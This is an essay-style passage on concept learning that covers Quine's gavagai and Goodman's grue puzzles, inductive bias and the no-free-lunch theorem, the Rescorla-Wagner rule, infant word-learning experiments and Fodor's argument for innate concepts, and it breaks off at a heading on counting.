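# Innate biases, association and correction in learning concepts

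## Why examples and corrections leave a concept open

Concept learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine comes to treat different things as instances of one kind. A child hears the word "dog" a few times and then applies it to breeds she has never met. Any set of examples fits many concepts, so the examples alone cannot settle which one the learner should adopt. Philosophers, developmental psychologists and computer scientists all start from this problem, called underdetermination. Something in the learner has to favour some concepts over others, and researchers have long disputed what it is. Nativists hold that much of it is built in, while empiricists hold that a few general ways of learning, given enough experience, supply nearly all of it. The same dispute now extends to AI systems trained on labelled data or on judgements of their outputs.

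Having a concept involves at least two abilities, sorting and inferring. Someone with the concept of a dog can tell dogs from other things and, when told that an unseen animal is a dog, can infer that it probably barks and eats dog food. Neither ability has to be perfect. According to lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Word learning*, none of us would know the word "gold" if knowing it required telling every piece of gold from everything else.

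The simplest account of how a learner acquires a concept is association, a link between two representations that strengthens as they occur together. A toddler chases the family dog, the mother says "dog" several times, and the sound and the animal become linked. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides point out that association leaves open what to link with the word. The toddler could link "dog" with the animal, but also with its fur, the chase or the table it hid under.

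Feedback gives a learner more information than exposure alone. Corrective feedback indicates that an answer was wrong, and may include the right answer ("No, that's a fox") or leave it out ("No"). Evaluative feedback is a score or comparison that indicates how good an output was but not what it should have been, such as a mark of six out of ten on an essay. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. The term does not imply prejudice or error. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances", a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden.

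### Gavagai and grue

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known illustration of underdetermination in 1960. A linguist is among people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but Samuelson and McMurray (2017), in *What does it take to learn a word?*, list "hopping", "fluffy" and "dinner" among the other candidates. More examples would rule out most of these. Hearing the word used for a sleeping rabbit, for instance, would count against "hopping". Quine also proposed alternatives that no number of examples could rule out. "Gavagai" might apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Both are present wherever there is a rabbit, so anyone who points at the rabbit also points at them.

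The linguist could point first at a rabbit's ear and then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and foot belong to one rabbit but are two parts, so the answer should show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". But asking the question requires a translation of "same". If the linguist translates that word as something like "belongs with", "rabbit part" can still fit every answer. Quine was writing about translation between adults, but psychologists applied his example to young children, and it has been the standard statement of the word-learning problem since.

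Nelson Goodman had set a different puzzle in 1954. Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations that support "all emeralds are green" thus equally support "all emeralds are grue", yet the first generalisation implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

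Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Let "bleen" cover blue things that someone examines before 2050 and green things that nobody does. A speaker raised on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue for things examined before 2050 and bleen for the rest, and would find our word the contrived one. Goodman called the predicates that we rightly extend to new cases projectible, and the puzzle is what makes them so. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that even if we were assured that it is justified to extend past patterns into the future, we still would not know which ones to extend, because the past always contains several.

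The two puzzles differ, though people often confuse them. Gavagai concerns what a word refers to. The rival translations fit every future rabbit equally well, so seeing more rabbits doesn't help. Grue concerns which regularities a learner may project. The rival terms have clear meanings and lead to conflicting predictions, so observing the 2051 emerald will distinguish green from this version of grue (though there will always be another version with a later date). A child learning a word faces both puzzles. One reading of "gavagai" in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides is a rabbit up to 2011 and carrots from then on, which is Goodman's puzzle in Quine's setting.

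### Eight objects and 256 categories

A small example shows how far labels can narrow down a category. Eight toys vary in size (large or small), colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square), with one toy for each combination. Each toy can be in or out of a category, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible categories. A teacher has one of them in mind and calls its members "daxes". The teacher says that the large red round, small red round and large red square toys are daxes, and that the large blue round and small blue square toys are not. Each label halves the number of categories that fit, so 8 remain after all five.

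Three toys have no label yet. These are the eight categories left, with what each implies for the three:

| Category that fits all five labels | Small red square | Large blue square | Small blue round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | in | out | out |
| Red things that are large or round | out | out | out |
| Red things and large squares | in | in | out |
| Red rounds and large squares | out | in | out |
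| Large reds and small rounds | out | out | in |
| Red things and small rounds | in | out | in |
| Red things, large squares and small rounds | in | in | in |
| Large squares, small rounds and the large red round toy | out | in | in |

Every column has four "in" and four "out", so as many of the surviving categories include the small red square toy as exclude it. The five labels therefore provide no evidence that it is a dax, although most people would guess that it is.

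Correction does not break the tie, because each correction settles only the toy it concerns. Suppose the learner guesses that the small red square toy is a dax and the teacher says no. This rules out four categories, including "red things", and leaves four. Two of those four include the large blue square toy and two exclude it, and the same is true of the small blue round toy. However many corrections the learner receives, any toy not yet corrected stays at even odds. A score gives the learner less information than separate corrections do. If the learner guesses on all three toys and hears only that two guesses were right, three categories remain, because any of the three guesses could be the wrong one. Three separate corrections would have left one category.

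A biased learner might have a hypothesis space (the set of generalisations it can represent) that holds only the six categories defined by a single feature: large, small, red, blue, round and square. The first dax rules out small, blue and square. The second is small, which rules out large, and the third is square, which rules out round. After three examples only "red" is left, and the learner can classify every remaining toy. But if the teacher meant "red things that are large or round", the learner will wrongly call the small red square toy a dax, and the correction will leave it with no hypothesis at all. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this problem in the learning programs of their day. If a program has a fixed language for describing concepts, and that language suits a concept badly, the program may be unable to describe the concept and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed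 that programs should extend the language as they learned.

A bias that rules out a class of hypotheses, or nearly does, is a constraint, but a bias can also be milder. A learner with a milder bias could admit all 256 categories and give each a prior probability, meaning one assigned before seeing any labels. If it gives "red things" nine times the weight of each other category, then after the five labels the small red square toy has a 75 per cent probability of being a dax, and the large blue square toy has a 25 per cent probability. With equal weights, both probabilities would be 50 per cent. A teacher's correction can still overturn the learner's preference for "red things".

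### Unbiased learners and the no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell made the same point in general form in 1980. A learner with no bias can represent every possible category and rejects one only if it conflicts with a label. For any case the learner has not seen, exactly half of the remaining categories include the case and half exclude it. The learner can therefore only repeat the labels it has seen, and it needs a bias to generalize beyond them.

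It is tempting to reply that a good enough method would find its own way. The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, where a learner receives cases with their right answers, closes off one version of that reply. The standard source is Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Call the true assignment of labels to cases the target function, and let A be any rule that turns labelled examples into predictions. Measure A's error only on cases outside its training examples. If all target functions are equally likely, then

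expected error of A on unseen cases = 1/2,

and this holds for every A. The toys show why. Whatever the learner predicts for the three unlabelled toys, one of the eight remaining categories makes all three predictions right, three make one wrong, three make two wrong, and one makes all three wrong. The average is one and a half errors out of three. A rule that predicts the opposite each time gets the same average, as does a coin.

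The result also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. Cross-validation tests several algorithms on held-back data and keeps the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. If all target functions are equally likely, as the theorem assumes, the two methods do equally well on new cases. Nobody would accept this as practical advice, which is a reason to question the assumption. It implies that the cases a learner has seen are no evidence about the cases it hasn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners then do equally well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough when the true labelling is simple.

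In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert treats the assumption as a tool for proving other results, not as a description of the world, and he warns against reading the theorems as an argument for it. He also replies to his critics that no particular algorithm is favoured just because some target functions are likelier than others. The algorithm has to suit the likely functions, and a preference for simplicity is one more assumption about which those are.

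For concept learning, a weaker claim is enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state, without assuming anything about how likely the targets are, that every fixed rule from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. So every rule has a bias that suits some worlds better than others. They add that many standard algorithms are not complete rules of this kind, because the user supplies a set of hypotheses along with the data and the algorithm does as well as it can relative to that set. There is still a bias, but it can come from the user's choice of hypotheses rather than from the algorithm.

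### Quine's concession and what it leaves in dispute

Conditioning also needs a bias, even if an animal that learns by reward needs no hypotheses. Quine conceded this, though he was sympathetic to the behaviourist account of how children learn their first words. In *Natural Kinds* (Quine 1969), he traced the puzzle of the grue emeralds to an "innate flair" for natural kinds. We project "green" because green things strike us as alike, and grue things do not. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* reproduces his argument from conditioning. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse is more like the circle. Some ordering of similarity must exist before learning begins, because if everything were equally like everything else, a reward for one response would carry over to nothing in particular and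 the animal could never form a habit.

Quine did not regard this as a defeat for empiricism, and rightly so, because an ordering of colours and shapes is much less than a concept of an object or a belief about how words work. He attributed the ordering to natural selection, in a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, and added that a person's sense of similarity changes with age and, in science, eventually gives way to standards that theory sets. The ordering is innate in the sense that it is not learned, but experience later revises it.

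Nobody in the debate defends a learner without bias. One open question is how rich the bias must be. It could be as minimal as Quine's ordering, or as specific as an assumption that a new word names a whole object. The answer depends partly on the evidence available to the learner. Samuelson and McMurray report from head-mounted camera recordings that a toddler often has only one or two objects in view when a parent names something. This reduces the number of objects the word could name, but does less to rule out an object's parts and properties.

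The bias may also be either domain-specific, applying to one subject such as word meanings, or general, applying to learning of any sort. Either kind can produce the same behaviour. A child who hears an unfamiliar word and picks the unfamiliar object may be relying on an assumption about words or, as Samuelson and McMurray suggest, may be drawn to whatever is newest.

A strong bias need not be innate, though the two are usually linked. An English speaker who hears a sound halfway between "red" and "raid" will take it for one word or the other. That bias is strong and specific to speech, but the speaker learned it, since other languages divide up the sounds differently. Quine's ordering of similarity, by contrast, is innate and covers far more than language. Evidence that children refuse to consider some meaning of a word is therefore evidence about how strong their bias is, but it does not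 settle whether they were born with it.

Any bias would satisfy Mitchell's argument, so it does not settle any of this, but it does limit what learning can explain. Gordon and desJardins treat choosing a bias as a search, so a program can learn one. But that search must also favor some candidates over others that fit equally well, and if the program learned that preference too, the same question arises about how it learned it. An empiricist can make the unlearned part small and general but cannot eliminate it.

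## The case for association and correction

Empiricists about concepts trace their view to John Locke and David Hume. Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the mind has no innate ideas and draws all its materials from experience. In the eighteenth, Hume described how ideas that occur together come to evoke each other. *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* links both philosophers to present research through their claim that events become associated when they occur at the same time. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner replaced ideas with behaviour and its rewards. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he treated a child's saying "dog" as a response that other people reinforce when a dog is present. A child gets a smile or a "yes" for saying the word near a dog but not near a cat, so she comes to say it around dogs.

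In Skinner's account, children depend on other people's reactions to learn words, but researchers dispute how often parents correct a wrong word. Later empiricists have mostly stopped treating such reactions as necessary. As *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent* explains, children learn many words with little overt teaching or feedback, so researchers have looked for ways children could learn without a teacher.

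The psychologists who now defend this view, among them Linda Smith, Larissa Samuelson and Bob McMurray, agree with their opponents that infants have biases in what they notice. Samuelson and McMurray mention an attraction to new things and to whatever is in the mother's hands, neither of which is specific to language. But these psychologists deny that a child needs innate concepts, or innate rules about words such as "a new noun names a whole object", to build a vocabulary.

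### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

A learner who linked "dog" equally with everything in view would end up with a great many useless links. It does better to strengthen a link only as far as the word still comes as a surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972 to explain conditioning, in which an animal learns, for instance, that a tone predicts a shock. To apply it to words, treat each thing in view as a cue and the word "dog" as the outcome. Every cue has a strength V, which measures how far the learner expects the word when that cue is present. After each episode, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

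ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, which is the learner's prediction. The outcome, λ, is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The cue's salience is α, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, and all the cues present share it.

Suppose αβ is 0.5 for everything, and a child hears "dog" several times while looking at a dog and nothing else. The first time, she expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the dog's strength rises from 0 to 0.5. The second time, the error is 0.5 and the strength rises to 0.75. The third time, the strength reaches 0.875, and after ten episodes it is above 0.999. From then on, a ball lies beside the dog whenever someone says "dog". The dog already predicts the word almost perfectly, so the error is below 0.001, and the ball gains less than 0.0005 in total, however often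 it appears. If the ball had been there from the start, both would have gained 0.5 in the first episode, their sum would have been 1, and neither would have changed again.

Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin reported it in rats in the late 1960s, and Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010), in *Knowledge as Process*, review evidence of it in human adults. They conclude that the strength of a cue depends on how well it predicts an outcome, given what the learner already knew, rather than on how often the two have occurred together. They also note that blocking resembles mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that a new word does not name a thing whose name they already know. The proposal that blocking helps children learn words is still largely conjecture, and they admit that they make it mostly without direct evidence.

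Under this rule, a child's own failed predictions can also correct her without a teacher, whereas Skinner gave that role to other people. For the child who saw the dog and the ball together from the start, each has a strength of 0.5. If she then sees the ball alone and nobody says "dog", the prediction is 0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the error is −0.5 and the ball's strength falls to 0.25. If she goes on meeting both situations, the dog's strength approaches 1 and the ball's approaches 0.

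### Learning across scenes

A child who already knows some words can use them to narrow down the meaning of a new one, but a one-year-old knows very few. *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* (Smith and Yu, 2008) describes how she could learn words without that help. She hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball, with no clue to which is which. Later she hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. Only the ball was present both times she heard "ball", so she can work out the word's meaning from the two scenes together, though not from either alone. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

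A simple count of pairings would be enough to settle "ball". The Rescorla-Wagner rule, applied separately to each word with αβ still at 0.5, gives these strengths after the two scenes:

| Word | Bat | Ball | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "bat" | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The child also learns "bat" correctly, because the ball was there in the second scene and nobody said "bat". "Dog" remains a tie. The ball had appeared earlier without that word, but the child did not expect a word she had never heard, so there was no error to learn from. Real learners seem to do better than the rule here. In an effect called latent inhibition, people and animals are slow to connect a cue with an outcome if the cue has already proved irrelevant to it.

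Smith and Yu tested 28 infants of about twelve months and 27 of about fourteen months. Each infant sat on her mother's lap and watched 30 slides of four seconds each. Every slide showed two brightly coloured shapes while a recorded voice spoke two made-up words, such as "bosa" and "gasser". The order of the words was unrelated to the positions of the shapes. There were six words and six shapes in all, and each word occurred ten times with its own shape and about twice with each of the others. The lesson took less than four minutes. The infants then heard one word at a time while the screen showed two shapes, the right one and another from the set.

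At both ages the infants looked longer at the right shape on average, and 46 of the 55 did so individually. The preference was reliable for four of the six words in each age group. The infants could not have learned this from any single slide, so it is good evidence that one-year-olds combine information across scenes. It is weaker evidence about what they learn, since a slightly stronger link between a word and a shape could make an infant look longer at the shape without knowing that the word refers to one thing. Smith and Yu acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish association from hypothesis testing. Each shape also had its own colour, so an infant who had linked "bosa" with a colour would have passed the test.

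Infants' attention and memory limit this kind of learning. *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning* (Smith, Suanda and Yu, 2014) describes a version in which one object stayed on the screen for five slides in a row while the other changed every time. The totals were the same as before, but about half of the infants looked only at the changing object and failed to learn the words. In an experiment by Haley Vlach and Scott Johnson, 16-month-olds learned only the pairs that appeared on successive slides, while 20-month-olds also learned pairs whose appearances were further apart.

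### Whether learners keep more than one guess

Six shapes on a white screen are much easier to keep track of than the things in a kitchen. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) used real scenes instead. They took 288 forty-second videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months, removed the sound, and put a beep where the parent had said a particular common noun or verb. They then asked 37 adults to guess the word. For 90 per cent of the videos, fewer than a third of the guesses were right. At least half of the viewers guessed the word correctly for only 7 per cent of the videos, and all of those words were concrete nouns such as "ball" or "horse".

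In a second experiment, 64 adults saw five videos for each of several nouns, with a nonsense word in place of the beep so that they could tell which videos belonged together. They wrote down a guess after each video. One group saw only uninformative videos. The others saw one informative video per word, in first, third or fifth place. Its position made a large difference to the final answers, though it should make none if learners add up the evidence from all the scenes. Participants who saw the informative video first gave the right word in 37 per cent of their final answers, against about 10 per cent for those who saw it third or fifth. The group with no informative video did not improve over the five videos.

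Medina and colleagues conclude that a learner makes a single guess, keeps it if the next scene is at all compatible with it, and otherwise makes a new one, without remembering other candidates. Their best evidence comes from participants who guessed wrong on an informative first video. If these participants had stored other candidates, the right answer should have been among them, and they should have recovered quickly. But they did no better on the next video than people who had guessed wrong on an uninformative first video. Forgetting even seemed to help. In a third experiment, participants took a break of one to three days before the informative video. When that video came last, their accuracy on it was 47 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without the break.

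These results are strong evidence against a learner that keeps a complete tally, but weaker evidence against association. Medina and colleagues treat the effect of order as a problem for statistical learning in general. But blocking is an effect of order, so order would also affect a learner who followed the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The missing runners-up are harder for an associationist to explain.

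In their reply, Smith and colleagues question whether the videos were typical. They cite a study using a similar method in which adults could readily identify about half of the things that mothers named to toddlers. Infants' views are also less cluttered than footage from a camera across the room, and adults who watched from the infant's viewpoint were more likely to combine evidence across scenes. Smith and colleagues also cite simulations by Yu and Smith in which very simple associative models reproduced the results of sophisticated hypothesis-testing models. A model's behavior depends not only on its learning rule but also on how much it takes in from each scene and how it retrieves what it has stored.

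I think this reply only partly defends learning by statistics, because clear naming moments suit a learner who makes one guess just as well as one who accumulates evidence. An associative learner that attends to one object and stores one link would also be hard to distinguish from a learner that makes a single guess. But the experiments leave doubt about how children learn. The five-video experiments tested only adults, who were identifying English words they already knew. Preschoolers took part only in a short version of the first experiment, which had one video per word and so could not show what they would carry over from one video to the next. Medina and colleagues suggest that an unchallenged guess can last a lifetime, whereas Samuelson and McMurray describe two-year-olds who picked the right object for a new word but had not yet learned the word, since they were at chance when tested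 on it five minutes later.

Gradual learning can also explain why children's vocabulary growth speeds up. Children add a word or two a week at first, then begin to add them much faster at around 18 months. McMurray showed mathematically that this acceleration doesn't require a new rule or a sudden realisation that things have names, as some psychologists had inferred. Suppose that a child is learning many words at once, and that a few are easy while most are moderately hard. In the early months, the child will have had enough exposure to learn only the easy ones. Later, many of the others reach that point at about the same time, so vocabulary grows faster. The same would happen to someone learning many recipes at once, so the effect isn't specific to words. A child could still have a new insight at around 18 months, but the acceleration is not evidence of one.

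### The associationist answer to Quine

If the child is accumulating links, Quine's puzzle may misdescribe her situation. His linguist is an adult who hears one word in one scene and can think of many things the speaker might mean. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* objects that learning from a single scene is "evidently not the same problem children actually face". The objection is fair for meanings such as "hopping" and "dinner", which other scenes could rule out, but it does not help rule out "undetached rabbit parts", which are present in every scene that contains a rabbit.

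Samuelson and McMurray have a better answer. They argue that the puzzle takes the adult's point of view. The head-camera recordings showed that a toddler has very little in view at once, and parents tend to name whatever she is already attending to. She does not have to reject "undetached rabbit part" if it never occurs to her. On this view, the candidate meanings are the things that capture her attention, and general facts about attention explain why there are so few. Attention can also mislead her. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out that infants tend to look at the most salient object in a scene, which is sometimes not the one the parent is naming. They would then link the word to the wrong object and need later scenes to correct the mistake.

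*Naming in young children* (Smith, Jones and Landau, 1996) tested whether this kind of automatic attention guides children when they extend a name to new objects. The experimenters made novel objects, each with a large base and smaller parts attached. One, a "fugle", was a piece of cork with a hinged wooden tab and a metal spring. Three-year-olds and adults judged either whether other objects were also fugles or whether they were like the first one. In some experiments they also saw the object's function, which depended on either the base or the parts. Adults took the function into account in both tasks, but children did so only when judging likeness. The children's naming changed only when the experimenters made the base larger and so more noticeable.

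Smith and colleagues describe a related study in *Knowledge as Process*. Children who heard "This is a riff" extended the word to things of the same shape, even when the object was a glittery silver-gold. When they heard "This is a riff one", which makes "riff" an adjective, they extended it by colour if the object glittered and by shape if it was a dull green. When the glittery object was under a spotlight, children often extended even the noun by colour. This is what one would expect if learned cues and brightness compete for the child's attention. If children followed a firm rule that nouns name shapes, the spotlight should not have changed how they extended the noun.

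Both studies support the claim that the process is automatic, but they are less informative about its origin, because an innate mechanism can be automatic too. The three-year-olds also disregarded function only when naming, as a nativist who believes in special constraints on words might have predicted. Smith's explanation is that children have learned what to attend to when they hear a name. The strongest test of this is a study in which she and her colleagues trained toddlers to attend to shape.

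### Where the cues come from

The Rescorla-Wagner rule adjusts the strengths of a list of cues, but it does not produce the list. The worked examples above used a dog and a ball because English speakers would choose those units. If "undetached dog parts" were added as a third cue, it would be present exactly when the dog is, so two equally salient cues would gain strength at the same rate, reach 0.5 each, and stay there however many dogs the child met. "Green" and "grue" would tie in the same way. A learner avoids these ties only if the odd cue is missing from the list or has very little salience. Quine's and Goodman's puzzles therefore arise for associations as well as hypotheses, and solving them depends on the cues rather than the rule.

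The list also limits which concepts the rule can learn. One category in the eight-toy example was "large reds and small rounds". Suppose the cues are large, small, red, blue, round and square. Among red squares, only the large one belongs to the category, so "large" needs more strength than "small". Among blue rounds, only the small one belongs, so "large" needs less strength than "small". No set of strengths can satisfy both requirements, so further correction does not help. An extra cue for the combination "large and red" would solve the problem, but the rule can only adjust the strengths of the cues already on the list.

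Models of word learning have often depended on such choices. One network that Smith and her co-authors cite learned to rely on shape for solid things and on material for non-solid ones, including new things. Its input consisted of features such as solidity, shape and material that adults had attributed to 300 kinds of thing two-year-olds can commonly name. The result is evidence that early vocabulary contains regularities an associative learner could use, but it does not explain how a child comes to register solidity or shape. A more recent model, in *Word learning as category formation*, extends a word from one example to the ordinary level of description ("dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle") because it gives certain features a privileged status.

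An associationist can answer that perception supplies the cues, and that associationism has always allowed this bias. Vision serves many purposes besides learning words, and researchers can use network models that start from raw images to test how many features a learner can find for itself. This answer is reasonable for colour and brightness but less convincing for objects. Smith and Yu's account of the bat and the ball assumes that the child can divide the scene into a bat and a ball, and can recognise the ball when it appears next to a dog. If infants can do that before experience could have taught them to, association begins from something much closer to a concept than an ordering of colours is.

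## The case for built-in concepts and constraints

The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot start without a list of cues, and nativists hold that much of the list is innate, though they disagree about how much. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new basic concept, and for a time he concluded that nearly every concept with a word of its own is innate, including the concept of a carburettor. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credits infants with six systems of early knowledge. Her colleague Susan Carey thinks that children start from something similar and then learn concepts that go beyond it. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed something narrower, that children approach new words with a few assumptions about what words can mean.

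### Fodor's argument

For Fodor, an innate concept need not be present at birth. Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that some become available only when a particular experience triggers them. Triggering differs from learning because the experience need not be evidence for anything. If the sight of a swan somehow gave a person the concept of Saturn, she would have acquired it without learning it.

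Fodor first gave the argument in 1975. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace it through three versions, and its core is this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if she can already represent its content.
3. A basic concept has no simpler concepts as parts, so a hypothesis with the right content has to use the concept itself.
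4. Therefore nobody can learn a basic concept.

In the toy example, the learner who could consider only six categories came to believe that daxes are red things, but she already had the concept of red, which was on her list from the start. Fodor called this fixing a belief and denied that it was concept learning. Assigning probabilities to the six categories makes no difference, because evidence only shifts probability among them and adds no new ones. Rule and Piantadosi extend the point to neural networks, whose design fixes in advance every setting that training could reach. They compare Fodor's claim to the fact that no program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before.

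Many empiricists could accept all four steps and hold that perhaps a few dozen basic concepts are innate and children assemble the rest. Jeffrey Siskind's model of word learning starts with concepts such as "cause", "go" and "up", and represents lifting something as causing it to go up. In 1981 Fodor ruled out this position by adding the claim that most concepts expressed by single words are basic, because attempts to define them fail. Someone who startles a pigeon causes it to go up but does not lift it. Fodor's own example was "paint". If a paint factory explodes and covers bystanders in paint, it has not painted them. Adding intention to the definition does not help, since Michelangelo intentionally covered the tip of his brush with paint but was not painting his brush. Fodor reasoned that if "lift" and "paint" have no definitions, the concepts have no parts and are therefore innate.

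Cain defends the claim about definitions against Steven Pinker, and the record of failed definitions supports it. But a concept could have parts without having a definition, if it consisted of a cluster of typical features or of pieces too small to count as concepts. Fodor rejected the first option because typical features don't combine properly (a goldfish is a typical pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish), but he had less to say against the second.

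He was also uneasy about his conclusion. "I don't expect you to be convinced", he wrote at the end of the 1981 paper. "I am not convinced myself." In 2008 he dropped the premise about definitions and argued that nobody can learn even a complex concept such as "green or triangular", because testing a hypothesis about it already requires thinking of things as green or triangular. But he no longer inferred that such concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype, and that a purely biological process then links the brain to the corresponding property.

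Most readers have found the conclusion incredible. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated every concept that later societies would need, and Patricia Churchland rejected the theory of mind behind the conclusion because it led there, but neither identified a false premise. Laurence and Margolis (2002) observe in *Radical Concept Nativism* that it has been surprisingly hard to say exactly where the argument goes wrong.

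### Whether a learner must already have the concept

Premise 2 is plausible if it means that someone testing a hypothesis can represent it at that moment. But Fodor needed the stronger claim that she had the concept before the learning began.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a dancer who missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant and tries to work out its eight moves by watching. Her first description of the sequence contains mistakes, so she watches again, correcting some of them and filling in gaps, until only one move is missing. On the last viewing she sees that the dancers cast up before the final turn. She is now sure of the whole sequence but has not yet put it together in a single thought. When she does, she acquires a new complex concept for which she already had all the evidence. A less confident dancer might put the sequence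 together and then watch once more to check it. Margolis and Laurence argue that even this would not be circular, because learning takes time and can include both acquiring the concept and confirming that it is the right one.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, attacks the same premise by distinguishing doing something from being able to do it. If Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 and gets number 58, she has drawn that ball without ever having had the ability to draw it. A learner could likewise arrive at a thought by chance without having been able to think it beforehand. Several computational models generate hypotheses in roughly this way. They change a random part of the current theory, compare how well both versions fit the observations, and usually keep the better one.

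Deigan applies this to magnets. A child at first divides things into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else, which attracts nothing. Then she finds paper clips, which stick to magnets but not to each other. A random change to her theory introduces a third class, and she keeps the new theory because it fits better. She can now think of things as magnetic whenever she likes, which she could not do before. If having a concept means being able to think with it, she has learned one by testing a hypothesis.

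A follower of Fodor could reply that ball 58 was in the bag all along. Deigan answers that the learner constructs hypotheses rather than drawing them from a store, much as a chess player can produce a sequence of legal moves that nobody has represented before. This seems right, but the rules of chess still determine which sequences are legal. Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who built the magnet model, conceded that Fodor's scepticism was in one sense justified, since their learner's grammar determines from the outset which theories it could ever reach. Deigan thinks they conceded too much. His reply refutes Fodor's 2008 claim that all concept learning is circular, but not his 1975 claim that a learner's starting materials limit what she can ever represent.

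How much nativism that claim implies depends on the starting materials. Rule and Piantadosi point out that some systems with fewer than two dozen rules are universal computers, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in this sense and concepts are computations, a small set of starting materials can in principle express every concept, leaving no expressive power to gain.

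People have limited memories, and Rule and Piantadosi use these limits to show how learning can still add to what people can think. Suppose a learner can combine at most five symbols at once. She cannot directly build a concept that needs six basic symbols, but she can build two smaller concepts from three symbols each, name them, and then combine the two names. Fodor had accepted in 1975 that devices like this extend what people can think in practice. He considered limits of memory theoretically uninteresting, but they matter to a theory of how children develop.

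If "innate" only means "possible to build from the concepts a learner starts with", then even the concept of a carburettor is innate. Nobody needs to deny that, but it doesn't explain why children learn "dog" early, or why they never seem to consider "grue". Those facts depend on which concepts are easy to build, and two sets of starting concepts can differ in this even if they can express all the same concepts. For example, "green" takes longer to express if the starting set has "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue". Fodor's argument is about what learners can represent, so it explains very little about their inductive bias.

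### Learning without testing hypotheses

An associationist would reject premise 1, since strengthening a link is not testing a hypothesis. Fodor thought there was no alternative to hypothesis testing. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a linguist's defence of him, quotes him as saying that the inductive theory of learning "is the only one we've got". He argued that learning, unlike a lucky bump on the head, has to depend on evidence, and he took weighing evidence to be testing hypotheses.

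Margolis and Laurence reply that a process can depend on the environment in the right way without the learner weighing anything. Someone who already has the concepts of black and swan can acquire the concept of a black swan when she first sees one. A student can acquire the concept of validity immediately on hearing it defined in a logic class. A mechanism that tracks properties could detect that two of them nearly always occur together and form a concept of their combination. These processes differ from surgery or a blow to the head because each reliably produces concepts that match what the person has encountered.

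In all three cases the learner assembles the new concept from old ones, so these cases don't explain how anyone acquires a basic concept. To explain that, Margolis and Laurence borrow Fodor's own theory of content. On this theory, a concept is about zebras if zebras reliably activate it and if mistakes, such as activating it for a horse, depend on that connection. To acquire the concept, a person therefore needs some internal mechanism that maintains the connection. She sees zebras, records their shape, stripes and gait, and attaches these to a new mental symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of a kind share a hidden nature, so she withdraws the label when she learns that the animal in front of her is a painted horse. If she had met giraffes instead, the same tendencies would have given her the concept of a giraffe, so she did not start with a mechanism specific to zebras that only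 had to be triggered.

Fodor objected that this describes learning some facts and thereby acquiring a concept, which is not the same as learning the concept. He pointed out that a person might acquire the mechanism by being dropped on her head. Margolis and Laurence answer that ordinary cases can still be learning even if a few freak cases are not, just as birds can generally fly even though penguins can't. That answer is convincing, and premise 1 looks like the weakest in the argument. But the account gives empiricists little support, because the learner has to pick out the zebra as an object, attend to its shape, and treat animals as having hidden natures. Margolis and Laurence are nativists themselves and think a general organisation of this kind is innate.

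Other proposals hold that learning changes the features themselves. In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry describe processes that transform the space of features in which a learner compares things, so that things that once seemed unlike come to seem alike. This would address the associationist's missing list of cues more directly than adjusting the strengths of cues could.

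### How children learn to count

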